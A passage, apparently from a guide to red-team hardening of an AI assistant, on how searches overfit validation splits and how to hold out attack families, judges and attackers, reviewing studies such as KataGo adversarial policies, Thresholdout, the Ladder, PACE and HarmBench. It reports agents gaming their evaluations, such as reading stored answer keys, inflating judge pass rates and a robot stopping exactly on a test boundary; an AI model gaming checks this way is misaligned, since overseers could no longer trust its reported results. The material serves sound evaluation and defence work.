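The models in Gallego's loop saw detailed scores and could design programs around them. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) shows that a search can choose a program that fits the test even if no program was written in response to a score. Smith, an independent researcher, had language-model agents write programs that find short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. He guided the search with a proxy test of 15 synthetic datasets, then scored the programs on 53 sets of real DNA, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

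In one run with feedback, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score kept improving. A similar decline occurred without feedback. Smith also had a pool of 114 programs, each written in a single attempt without any score. When a simulation drew programs at random from this pool and picked the one with the best proxy score, the chosen program did worse on real DNA as more programs were drawn. The program with the highest proxy score in the pool happened to do very badly on real DNA, and a larger draw was more likely to include it.

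A second pool, written from a different prompt, contained no such program, and larger draws from it led to better choices. The decline therefore depended largely on one program. This shows that the failure can happen without feedback, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

So hiding the validation scores from the people who write the invented team's defences does not fully solve the problem. Even if they wrote all 48 defences before seeing any score, the team could still pick the one that deletes last paragraphs. A nearly perfect score is also a reason to look more closely. In Smith's study, the best program on real DNA scored 0.882, although its run had never exceeded 0.836 on the proxy. Some programs that scored about 1.0 on the proxy scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on real DNA or found no patterns at all.

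### Attacks can fit one opponent

An attack can overfit to its target, just as a program can overfit to its benchmark. In an early example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker against frozen versions of the Go program KataGo. The attacker exposed a weakness that Tseng and colleagues later tried to remove.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Anyone who tested the repaired program with that attacker alone would have called it safe. But a new attacker, trained against the repaired program, learned a different trick and won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead.

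This new attacker started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions whenever it won often enough. By the time it could beat the latest version, it could also beat one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it no longer did well against the early version. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of KataGo have different weaknesses.

The specialisation also made defences look better than they were. After KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, the attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for about 1,150 more GPU-days. Using a variant of its original strategy, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo examined far more positions before each move.

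A saved attack can fail against a new target even if the target shares the weakness. Against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. But a human expert learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and used it to beat Leela Zero. The expert also won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. A team that tests an attack on a second model should therefore let the attacker adapt before concluding that the model is safe.

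### Which gains survived in Anthropic's studies

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which language-model agents did alignment research by improving a score over many rounds. Both studies tested in several ways whether the results held outside the search.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the true labels. On data about which chatbot answers people prefer, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of the existing methods that two of the researchers had tuned over seven days. But the agents could have their predictions scored on the test set as often as they liked, which in effect made it a validation split.

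Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, adjusting settings but not the method. The best idea worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried a third idea, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn a strong enough signal from the model, so the trial doesn't prove the idea can't work at that scale.

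Their separate test on unfamiliar data did not expose some shortcuts. In the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the programming data, they grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more reliable. Methods that used such shortcuts also did well on the unfamiliar data, because the shortcuts still worked on its harder problems.

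In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and obeying injected instructions. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test items, and they didn't know which other benchmark the researchers had withheld.

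| Test | What differed from the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld benchmark | New scenarios, subject matter or format | Better than the untrained model for all ten failures |
| Larger models | 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The gains on the withheld benchmark remained |
| Petri audits of 1, 3 and 5 turns | Another model invents new situations and holds a conversation | Better than the untrained model in almost every case |
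| Following exact instructions | An ability that the agents had to preserve but not improve | Worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them |

Ten successes out of ten are unlikely to be luck, but beating the untrained model is a modest standard, since a method could lose most of its gain and still meet it. The withheld benchmarks also differed in difficulty. The power-seeking benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents had already used. The injected-instructions benchmark switched from text tasks to an agent with tools, and the jailbreak benchmark had a new family of attacks and a new grader. The last two benchmarks are more informative for a red team.

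Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and in the audits. They point out that this made the benchmark a validation split for that choice, and that the Petri audit was the real test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so a bias in its judging could affect all the audit results.

They also had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The result shows that the search can improve a near-production model's score, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the agents were optimising the Petri score itself.

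The study's check on general abilities missed the losses in instruction following because, with 200 test items, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found that agents that improved only one benchmark didn't produce results that generalised. Variety in the search and validation splits can therefore help prevent overfitting, and the test split detects what remains.

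### Choosing what to hold out

A test split reveals fit only if it changes the feature that a candidate may have relied on. The invented team should therefore look for everything its search cases have in common and hold out a different version of each. Four features matter in most campaigns:

| What to hold out | The fit this can reveal | What the invented team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families | A defence recognises tricks it has seen | Score the final defence on ten unused families |
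| Targets | A defence or attack works with only one model | Repeat the test with a different model behind the assistant |
| Judges | The outputs please one judge | Have people or a different judge score the same outputs |
| Attackers | A defence stops only one attacker's habits | Give a new attacker time to adapt to the final defence |

JANUS held out attackers in this way when testing its frozen defences. The team should change one feature at a time where it can. If it introduces new families, a new judge and a new attacker together and the ASR rises, it won't know which change was responsible.

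The families show most clearly why a random split of single scenarios isn't enough. If the team had shuffled its 400 scenarios and put 200 in the search split, any given family of ten would have had only about a 0.09% chance of being left out of that split. There would have been about a 97% chance that all 40 families appeared in it, leaving no new tricks in the test.

Now suppose the original assistant has an ASR of 12%, and the final defence stops 90% of the successful attacks if it has seen their trick but only 10% if it hasn't:

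| Test split | Tricks the defence has not seen | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random scenarios | None | 1.2% |
| 1,000 random scenarios from the same 40 families | None | 1.2% |
| 100 scenarios from ten unused families | All | 10.8% |

With the random split, the team would report that it had stopped nine out of ten successful attacks. Using 1,000 scenarios instead of 100 would cut the standard error from about 1.1 points to 0.3, but the estimate would be no closer to 10.8%. With the split by families, the team would see that the defence barely works on new tricks.

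Both figures can be useful, because real attackers use old tricks as well as new ones. If a share q of attacks uses new tricks, the expected ASR in this example is

1.2% + 9.6% · q

At q = 30%, it is about 4.1%. The team could estimate both parts by writing a few new scenarios for each of the 20 search families and scoring them separately from the unused families.

Splitting by families makes the test more relevant but less precise. In the worst case, the ten test families count as ten observations. Even if no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the share of new tricks that would work is then 26%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 families. Three scenarios from each would make 87, fewer than the team's current 100 scenarios, so a team that wants to make claims about new tricks should collect more families rather than more examples of each.

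The test families also have to be hard to guess. If the team takes them from a public list of 30 tricks, a defence writer can add a rule for each entry without seeing the test split. Gallego proves a limit on how much such rules can inflate a score. If a candidate has special rules for L named values, the likeliest value has probability μ, and the loop scores N cases drawn at random, the expected inflation is at most

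2σL · √(μ/N)

where σ is the most that a rule can change the score on a case. Take 15 rules and 100 cases. With 30 equally likely tricks, the limit is 0.55σ. With 5,000 equally likely values, such as the exact length of an email in words, it is 0.04σ. The team should therefore vary features with many possible values and avoid obvious ones such as round numbers. Two of Gallego's hidden tests caught fingerprinted programs only because the sizes 192 and 1,536 weren't powers of two, for which the models had written special code.

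This limit doesn't apply to rules that cover a whole range, such as "delete the last paragraph of any long email". To catch those, the team also has to change the kind of data it tests on. If the search used mostly personal messages, the team could test the assistant on a mailbox full of automated notices. Test scenarios that an outsider writes after the registration also help.

On the held-out cases, the team should measure how well the assistant works as well as whether the attack fails. In Gallego's study, a check for correct answers would have caught only 2 of the 16 failures, because the fingerprinted programs gave correct answers but took too long. A defence can fail in a similar way if it removes the injected instruction from a familiar email but discards every unfamiliar email whole. The team would detect this only by measuring utility under attack on the ten unused families.

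The original assistant's ASR on the same families shows how much room there is for improvement. If it is only 2%, a small gain would resemble the two cases without headroom in Gallego's audit and would not be evidence that the defence had fitted the validation split.

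## Keeping the validation split usable across rounds

The invented team can score its test split only once, so it relies on the validation split during the rounds. The validation split becomes less trustworthy each time the team uses it to choose a candidate. Several methods slow this down. Writing new scenarios for every round takes the most work. The other methods keep the same scenarios and limit what the search can learn from them. None of these methods catches a defence that fits something all the scenarios share, like the one that deletes last paragraphs.

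### Fresh cases every round

In each round, the team scores the incumbent and the new candidates on a batch that no earlier round has used, keeps the best, and moves the batch to the search split. By Hu and Tang's formula, picking the best of four on 100 new scenarios still overstates that round's gain by 1.7 points, but the overstatement doesn't carry over because the next round scores the winner again on a new batch.

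Each new batch also gives an unbiased score for the incumbent, because the team chose the incumbent before seeing the batch. But if the team stops because one of these scores looks good, that selection biases the score too, and the team needs one more new batch for the score it reports.

To use fresh validation scenarios in each of twelve rounds, the team would need 1,200 scenarios from 120 families, three times as many scenarios as it has for all purposes. At twenty minutes each, writing them would take 400 hours. Spreading the existing 100 scenarios over the rounds is a poor substitute because, with eight scenarios a round, the overstatement rises to about 8 points and the comparison between two defences has a standard error of about 11 points. Fresh cases are therefore practical mainly where a program can write new ones and check the outcomes.

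### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

The team can instead divide its validation split in two. It picks the best of the four candidates on 50 scenarios, scores only that candidate and the incumbent on the other 50, and accepts the candidate if it wins there as well. In the first round, the candidate's score on the second 50 is unbiased before the team applies the acceptance rule, because the team didn't use those scenarios to choose the candidate.

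Both steps become less precise with 50 scenarios instead of 100. The standard error of the difference between two defences rises from 3.2 to 4.5 points, and the real benefit of choosing among the four candidates falls from 1.4 to 1.1 points a round. This may help explain why such a rule did not beat greedy acceptance in Hu and Tang's loops.

The confirmation half also becomes less reliable with repeated use. By the twelfth round, the incumbent may have passed several checks on the same 50 scenarios, partly by luck. The team can slow this by confirming only after rounds four, eight and twelve, for example, which reduces the number of checks from twelve to three, but it might then spend up to four rounds building on a bad change.

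### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed an algorithm called Thresholdout that reveals something about the validation split only when the search split gives a misleading answer. For each candidate, a program does the following:

1. It calculates the candidate's ASR on the search split and on the validation split.
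2. If the two differ by no more than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the search ASR.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the validation ASR with a little noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. If a defence has an ASR of 5% on the search split and 7% on the validation split, the team receives the answer 5% and learns only that the two rates roughly agree. If the validation ASR is 14% instead, the team receives an answer near 14% and learns that the defence works mainly on the scenarios its writers have seen. The noise limits how much any single validation scenario affects the answers, which makes it hard for a search to fit its candidates to individual scenarios.

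Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They put half the examples in a training set and half in a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could exceed 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

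These experiments used much looser settings than the proof requires. Even with a budget of one, the proof requires about five million validation cases to keep answers for 48 candidates within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's values for direct use. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the method suits very large datasets with many queries.

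The hypothetical team would also use up its budget on false alarms. If a defence has a true ASR of 8% on both splits, sampling error alone will make the two scores differ by more than four percentage points about 23% of the time. The team also assigned different families to each split, so one split may be harder, and Thresholdout would repeatedly count that difference as overfitting.

### The Ladder

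Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, dealt with the same problem in data competitions, where entrants can submit many times and see a score each time. Their algorithm keeps a record of the best score so far. In terms of ASR, where lower is better, it works like this:

if ASR(candidate) < record − η, report the new ASR, rounded to a multiple of η, and make it the record; otherwise, report the old record again

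The margin η hides small differences in score, so a search can't build on them. Blum and Hardt tested this on 4,000 hidden labels with the attack described earlier, which combines lists of random answers by majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed an accuracy far above the true 50%, while the Ladder's score was off by only about as much as the best random list beat 50% by luck. Each new record is harder to beat by chance, so only a few lists receive a useful score.

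With k submissions and n cases, the Ladder's worst-case error scales as (log k / n)^(1/3), which grows much more slowly with k than an ordinary leaderboard's √(k/n). No method can do better than √(log k / n), the rate for candidates fixed in advance. The ordinary winner's curse therefore remains, and a candidate that beats the record by a clear margin will often have been lucky.

For 48 candidates and a margin of five points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 37,000 scenarios to guarantee that the reported record is within ten points of the true value. They also provide a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the candidate and the record holder. If the invented team's record holder has an ASR of 12% and a candidate disagrees with it on ten scenarios, the margin is about 3.2 points. A candidate with 10% is within that margin, so the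 team still sees 12%, while for a candidate with 8% it sees 8%. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because it doesn't account for how often the team repeats it or for candidates designed in response to earlier answers.

The restriction did little harm on real data. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the result doesn't show how much the Ladder would help where overfitting is common.

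The team should keep one record for the whole campaign. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. If five attackers each had their own record and shared what they learned, the team would need about five times as many scenarios.

### One bit for each candidate

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further. Their research agents, based on Claude Opus, submitted a model and learned only whether it had beaten the best one so far. The researchers compared three such runs with three in which the agents saw the full score, on each of their eight datasets, which covered census records, gene expression, text, images and a reward model.

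On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on held-out data. The changes that mattered were apparently large enough to detect from a yes or no. Each dataset had at least 5,000 validation items, so those answers were also fairly reliable. With only 100 scenarios, many more of the answers would be due to chance, so the result may not carry over to a small red-team split.

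The other half of the study tested the 32-token descriptions mentioned earlier. Fresh agents working from them came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it for 38 of 41 saved models. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Fresh agents given a blank description reached only about the level of the first saved model, so the descriptions contained the useful part of the search.

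Bertran and colleagues then used failure to reproduce as a test for overfitting. They took the 102 checkpoints, or saved results, from the runs in which agents could see the validation items. On several tasks, they had also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or by adding wrong labels. For each checkpoint, a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from a 128-token description. In the table, a checkpoint is overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its held-out score:

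| | Fresh agent fell short by more than 5% | Fresh agent came close |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every overfitted checkpoint and raised six false alarms. The overfitting was easy to detect, though, because the agents had mostly trained on the validation items, and a fresh agent without those items can't reproduce their results. Ordinary selection luck has a much smaller effect. If a defence stops 95% of attacks on the validation split and 92% on unused scenarios, the relative gap is about 3%, which is too small to reach either threshold.

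A short description can also convey a bad strategy. A fresh writer told to "delete the last paragraph" would match the original validation score. Reproduction can therefore expose a defence that depends on details of particular scenarios, but not one that depends on a simple feature all the scenarios share.

### What the guarantee is worth with 100 scenarios

One-bit feedback comes with a bound on how far the validation score can be from the true one. After each query, the agent knows only the training data and a string of yes-or-no answers. The first answer is always yes, because there is no earlier model to beat. With T queries, the j-th improvement can therefore follow at most

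Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1)

different patterns of answers. Each pattern leads to one particular model, whatever the validation items are, so at most Nⱼ models could appear at that point.

For any one model chosen without the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on n items is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²). Bertran and colleagues multiply this by Nⱼ to cover every possible model. They divide the permitted error probability of 5% equally among the K improvements they allow, and solve for ε:

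εⱼ = √( ln(2·Nⱼ·K / 0.05) / (2n) )

They allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. For the first improvement N is 1, and for the seventh it is about 14 million. The number of items then determines the bound:

| Validation items | Bound at the first improvement | Bound at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 points | 33 points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
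| 20,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

Keeping the bound for the seventh improvement to five points takes about 4,400 items. A tighter version of the bound, which works for yes-or-no outcomes such as ASR, gave intervals of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, where the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points. Both versions require the number of queries and the number of improvements to be fixed beforehand, so a team using the bound has to put both numbers in its registration.

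Suppose the invented team scores its original assistant and then 48 candidates, and agrees to accept at most two. There are 1,128 possible patterns for the second acceptance, and the simple bound is 24 points. If the final defence has a validation ASR of 4%, the tighter version shows only that its true ASR is below about 21%. The original assistant's measured ASR was 12%, so the guarantee can't establish that the defence is an improvement. The bound would be wider if the scenarios were related.

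With 100 scenarios, the guarantee is almost too loose to be useful, so the claim has to rest on an untouched test split. If attacks succeed against the final defence in 4 of the 100 test scenarios, and the scenarios are independent, the exact 95% interval for its ASR runs from 1% to 10%. One-bit answers are still worth using during the rounds, since they need no extra scenarios and give the search less information to fit. The guarantee covers the worst possible search, and the actual error will usually be much smaller.

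### Betting on one candidate at a time

The Ladder controls what information the search receives from the validation split, but the team also needs a rule for accepting candidates. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an anytime-valid test, which maintains its error rate no matter how often the team checks the results or when it stops. A group-sequential design requires the team to plan these checks in advance.

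The test works like a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, one at a time. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the cases on which the two differ. On each of these, it bets half its wealth that the candidate will be the one that succeeds:

candidate wins: wealth × 1.5

candidate loses: wealth × 0.5

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of these cases, and the average wealth stays at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the team accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so acceptance takes at least eight wins.

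The invented team's original assistant fails only 12 validation scenarios, and a defence would have to repair eight of them without breaking any others. If it breaks one, it needs ten repairs, and if it breaks three, it needs 13, which is more than there are failures to repair. The team's rule for preference rounds, five repairs and no new failures, is easier to meet because it assumes the team checks a fixed set of scenarios only once.

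The size of the bet also matters. A candidate that wins 60% of the differing cases is clearly better than the incumbent, but if each bet is half the test's current wealth, that wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per case, so more data would usually make acceptance less likely. If each bet is a fifth of the wealth, the wealth typically grows, but it takes about 150 differing cases to reach 20, or about 1,500 scenarios if the two systems differ on 10% of them.

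ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 validation questions and a separate audit on 120 questions. In one experiment, each starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was known to improve results greatly. The plain keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain in the audit. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. Both rules gave the 1.5B model the same final accuracy. The 3B model's average was higher with PACE, but the difference was within the noise for five runs of each rule.

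Another experiment had no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes a run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under the keep-if-better rule. When ZayxShawn made the known improvement smaller, however, PACE gained 14 points and the keep-if-better rule gained 18. PACE therefore helped mainly by avoiding pointless changes, and it sometimes missed a little real improvement. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in the main comparisons.

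The guarantee applies to one candidate that the team fixes before the bet begins. If the team scores four candidates on the validation scenarios and then bets on the best one using the same scenarios, it already knows that this candidate wins more often there. With four useless candidates, the chance that at least one reaches a wealth of 20 can be close to 20%. The team can restore the 5% limit by raising the threshold to 80, which takes 11 straight wins. For all 48 candidates, the threshold is 960, which takes 17 straight wins and is impossible to reach with the team's 12 failures. Choosing the best candidate on the search split avoids this problem, because that choice doesn't depend on the validation results.

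Reusing scenarios also voids the guarantee. In the simplest case, a second pass within the same bet makes four wins look like eight. Less obviously, if the team designs a new defence between rounds using earlier validation results, its chance of winning on those scenarios can exceed one half even though it is no better on new ones. ZayxShawn concedes that the proof doesn't cover such reuse and calls its effect "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim".

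The rule also fails when scenarios are related. If eight scenarios use the same trick and a defence stops it, the team may see eight wins from a single success. It should therefore bet once per family of related scenarios, which leaves at most ten bets on its validation split.

### Inference after the search has ended

A team may want to evaluate the search method as well as the candidate it produced. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for this called SIREN, which runs after the search. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of cases that the search never used. SIREN repeatedly splits the pool in half at random (ten times in the main experiments). In each split, the candidates' scores on one half determine their weights, and their scores on the other half go into the estimate, which is the weighted average over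 all the splits.

SIREN calculates the margin of error by repeatedly giving the cases random weights and recalculating an approximation of the result. This accounts for how the cases affect both the choice of candidate and the final score. An ordinary interval around the winner's score leaves out the uncertainty in the choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, with two search methods, eleven open models and four budgets. When they chose the winner and scored it on the same cases, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. For mathematics with random search, that score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in 21 of 44 comparisons. Choosing on one half of the cases and scoring on the other half gave the correct answer in 35 comparisons, and SIREN did so in 42.

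This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used, that rule gives similar candidates almost equal weights. If two defences stop 90% and 96% of attacks, their weights are 48.5% and 51.5%. SIREN then estimates the result of deploying one of them almost at random, which is about 93%. That figure is too low for a team that deploys the better one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gaps can include differences between reporting rules as well as errors.

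A sharper weighting would favour the better defence more strongly, but SIREN's theory requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the procedure picked the top-scoring candidate, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with SIREN's weights.

SIREN suits questions such as which of two attack methods does better at a given budget, if the team is interested in the whole shortlist. Its guarantee applies only to the search already run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team ran the search again. For a claim about one frozen defence, the team can score it on the test split without any special procedure.

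### Choosing a protection

With 100 validation scenarios, twelve rounds and expensive new cases, the team has few options. It should have the scoring program report only whether a candidate met the acceptance rule, and keep one record for the whole campaign. If the team also wants to stop at a target ASR, the program can report whether the target was met. The case counts in the table are rough guides based on the calculations above and assume independent cases.

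| Validation cases | Rounds or queries | New cases | Protection during the rounds | Basis of the final claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any number | Cheap; a program can write and check them | A fresh batch every round | One more fresh batch, scored after the last round |
| About 100 | One to three rounds | Expensive | Choose on one half, confirm on the other | The test split |
| About 100 | Four rounds or more | Expensive | One-bit answers | The test split |
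| Several hundred per candidate | A few candidates, each fixed in advance | Affordable | PACE, with new cases for each candidate | The test split |
| 4,400 or more | Up to 50 queries and seven improvements | Expensive | One-bit answers, with both limits registered | The bound of Bertran and colleagues, or a test split for a narrower interval |
| 10,000 or more | Hundreds of queries | Expensive | The Ladder, or Thresholdout if both splits come from the same source | The test split, because practical settings fall outside the proofs |

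## What to report

A team could truthfully report that its defence cut the attack success rate on the validation split from 12% to 5% whether it had tried two defences or 200, and whether it had followed its stopping rule or stopped because it liked the number. The table lists the facts a reader needs to tell these cases apart, along with a mistake that could result from leaving each one out.

| What to report | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
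|---|---|
| The registered rule and every departure from it | The team set its threshold before it knew the scores |
| Why each run stopped | The attacker ran out of ideas, when the team ran out of money |
| Rounds, candidates and queries spent | Three accepted changes are three improvements |
| How often the team scored each split | The validation score is as trustworthy as a test score |
| Validation and test scores side by side | The whole gain will carry over to new cases |
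| The starting version's score on the same unused cases | The defence explains a low final score, when the cases were easy |
| Gate and regression results, including rejected rounds | The defence has no cost for users |
| Failed runs | The method works every time |
| Seeds and complete reruns | Another campaign would end in the same place |
| Attempts per behaviour | One attack is stronger than another, when it only had more tries |
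| The judge's error rate on outputs from the last rounds | Attacks became rarer, when the judge became worse at recognising them |

The number of candidates matters because a loop can accept changes even when none of them helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that a keep-if-better loop will accept an expected 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1) of N useless candidates if their errors are independent and scores never tie. That is 2.9 acceptances for 25 candidates and 4.2 for 99, and it would be about 3.5 for the invented team's maximum of 48. The true number would be lower because real candidates resemble one another and often tie on 100 scenarios. Even so, a list of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress unless the team also reports how many it tried.

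The report should also state whether the final version is the last attempt or the best-scoring one, since the two often differ. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a worse attempt.

Teams easily forget to report repairs made by people. In a robotics study by Wang, also discussed by Chen and colleagues, people repaired the surrounding software about twice for every new skill the loop accepted. A reader who didn't know this would credit the loop with work that people did. The accepted skills passed their tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, partly because it had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the test counted as reaching the object.

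### What published studies leave out

Most published work on self-improving systems would leave several rows of the table blank. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit in which Arce examined 41 papers on self-improving agents and found that they commonly omit controls needed for a valid result. According to the audit's title, most of the papers fail two or more "evaluation traps".

Chen and colleagues give detailed counts from a larger census of papers on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements are meant to help it improve further. They found 173 records, of which 114 described a loop that had been run and evaluated. In 90 of those 114, the authors called their own system recursively self-improving. Few of the loops involve an adversary, but they propose, score and keep candidates as a hardening campaign does.

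| What the authors reported | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| A score on tasks not used for any selection | 60% |
| The uncertainty of the main result | 51% |
| A comparison with another method at the same budget | 37% |
| Two or more complete reruns, each scored outside the loop | 22% |
| A control run with feedback removed or randomised | 19% |
| The loop's own score and an independent score for the same rounds | 11% |

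Even these figures are probably too generous. A language model helped code the studies, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30. The two sets of codes differed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader agreed with the person on 174 of them. Of the 22 self-described recursive systems in that sample, only 45% had a score on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% had two or more independently scored reruns.

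Reporting may be improving. Among papers posted in or after September 2026, 66% included a score on unused tasks, compared with 46% of earlier papers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 40 percentage points, so the change could be due to chance.

An omission can hide a failure, but it doesn't show that a result is wrong, because the researchers may have run a check and not mentioned it. Of the 114 studies, 24 contained evidence that a gain measured inside the loop carried over only partly or not at all. For 64 of the 90 self-described recursive systems, readers couldn't tell from the published scores whether the gain carried over.

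Complete reruns are often missing because they are expensive, and 73% of the 90 studies had only one run or didn't state the number. Repeating the final measurement takes much less work and can expose a lucky score. The Athanor study scored 23 winning candidates again with new seeds, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. But only a rerun of the whole loop can show whether the search would find an equally good candidate again. Chen and colleagues recommend that a team that can't afford a rerun limit its claim to the one run it has.

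### Attempts, answer length and the judge

Reports of attack success rate (ASR) need further detail, because small choices in measurement can change the rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued this in *HarmBench*, which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. One overlooked choice, the amount of text the target model generated for the judge to assess, could change the ASR by up to 30%. They fixed this length at 512 tokens and split their 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. They ruled out tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning.

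This standard made the answers comparable, but the attacks still differed greatly in effort. One method just asked for the harmful content. Another, GCG, optimised a string of text against the target, which took 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for each attack on a 7B model. A reader comparing two success rates therefore also needs the number of queries and the computing time.

In the HarmBench set-up, the target also always chooses its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt produces the same answer. Many chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so reports on them also need to give the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues go further and ask when two success rates can be compared at all.

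*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for iterative safety training, and Tava used the HarmBench classifier to judge the attacks. The classifier accepts only 2,048 tokens at once, so the program sometimes had to shorten an answer before judging it. Tava logged how often this happened. An unreported cut could make a harmful answer look harmless if the harmful part came at the end.

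Tava's results also show why one success rate isn't enough. After training, the success rate for eight tries (ASR@8) was 100% in all three runs, but the rate for one try (ASR@1) was 73%, 58% and 81%. Before training, ASR@1 was at most 4%, while ASR@8 was 15% to 23%. ASR@8 is more informative when attacks rarely succeed, and ASR@1 is more informative when they usually do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 likewise gives both the success rate per try and the share of scenarios broken within 200 tries.

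The judge needs testing before the first round and after the last. Mazeika and colleagues suggest three difficult kinds of answer for the first test: one that begins with a refusal and then complies, harmless text on a random subject, and an answer to a different harmful request. A judge that fails on these is unfit for the search, because the search will exploit its mistakes.

A judge that passes this test may not stay accurate, because the search changes the outputs it has to judge. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study by Zhou in which the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a 100% pass rate in loops that rewrite prompts, when true capability was 68%. Wahi catalogued eleven such failures of the evaluation signal, including agents that read stored answer keys.

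A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes are different. Chen and colleagues express this as

expected measured gain = expected true gain + λ · expected growth in the first judge's bias

Here λ is the share of the first judge's bias that the second judge also has. If the first judge's score rises 22 points through bias alone and λ is 0.5, the second judge's score will rise 11 points without any real improvement. Testing on unused cases doesn't remove this error. To measure it, the team needs people or a fixed check to label outputs from the final version.

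### Words that claim too much

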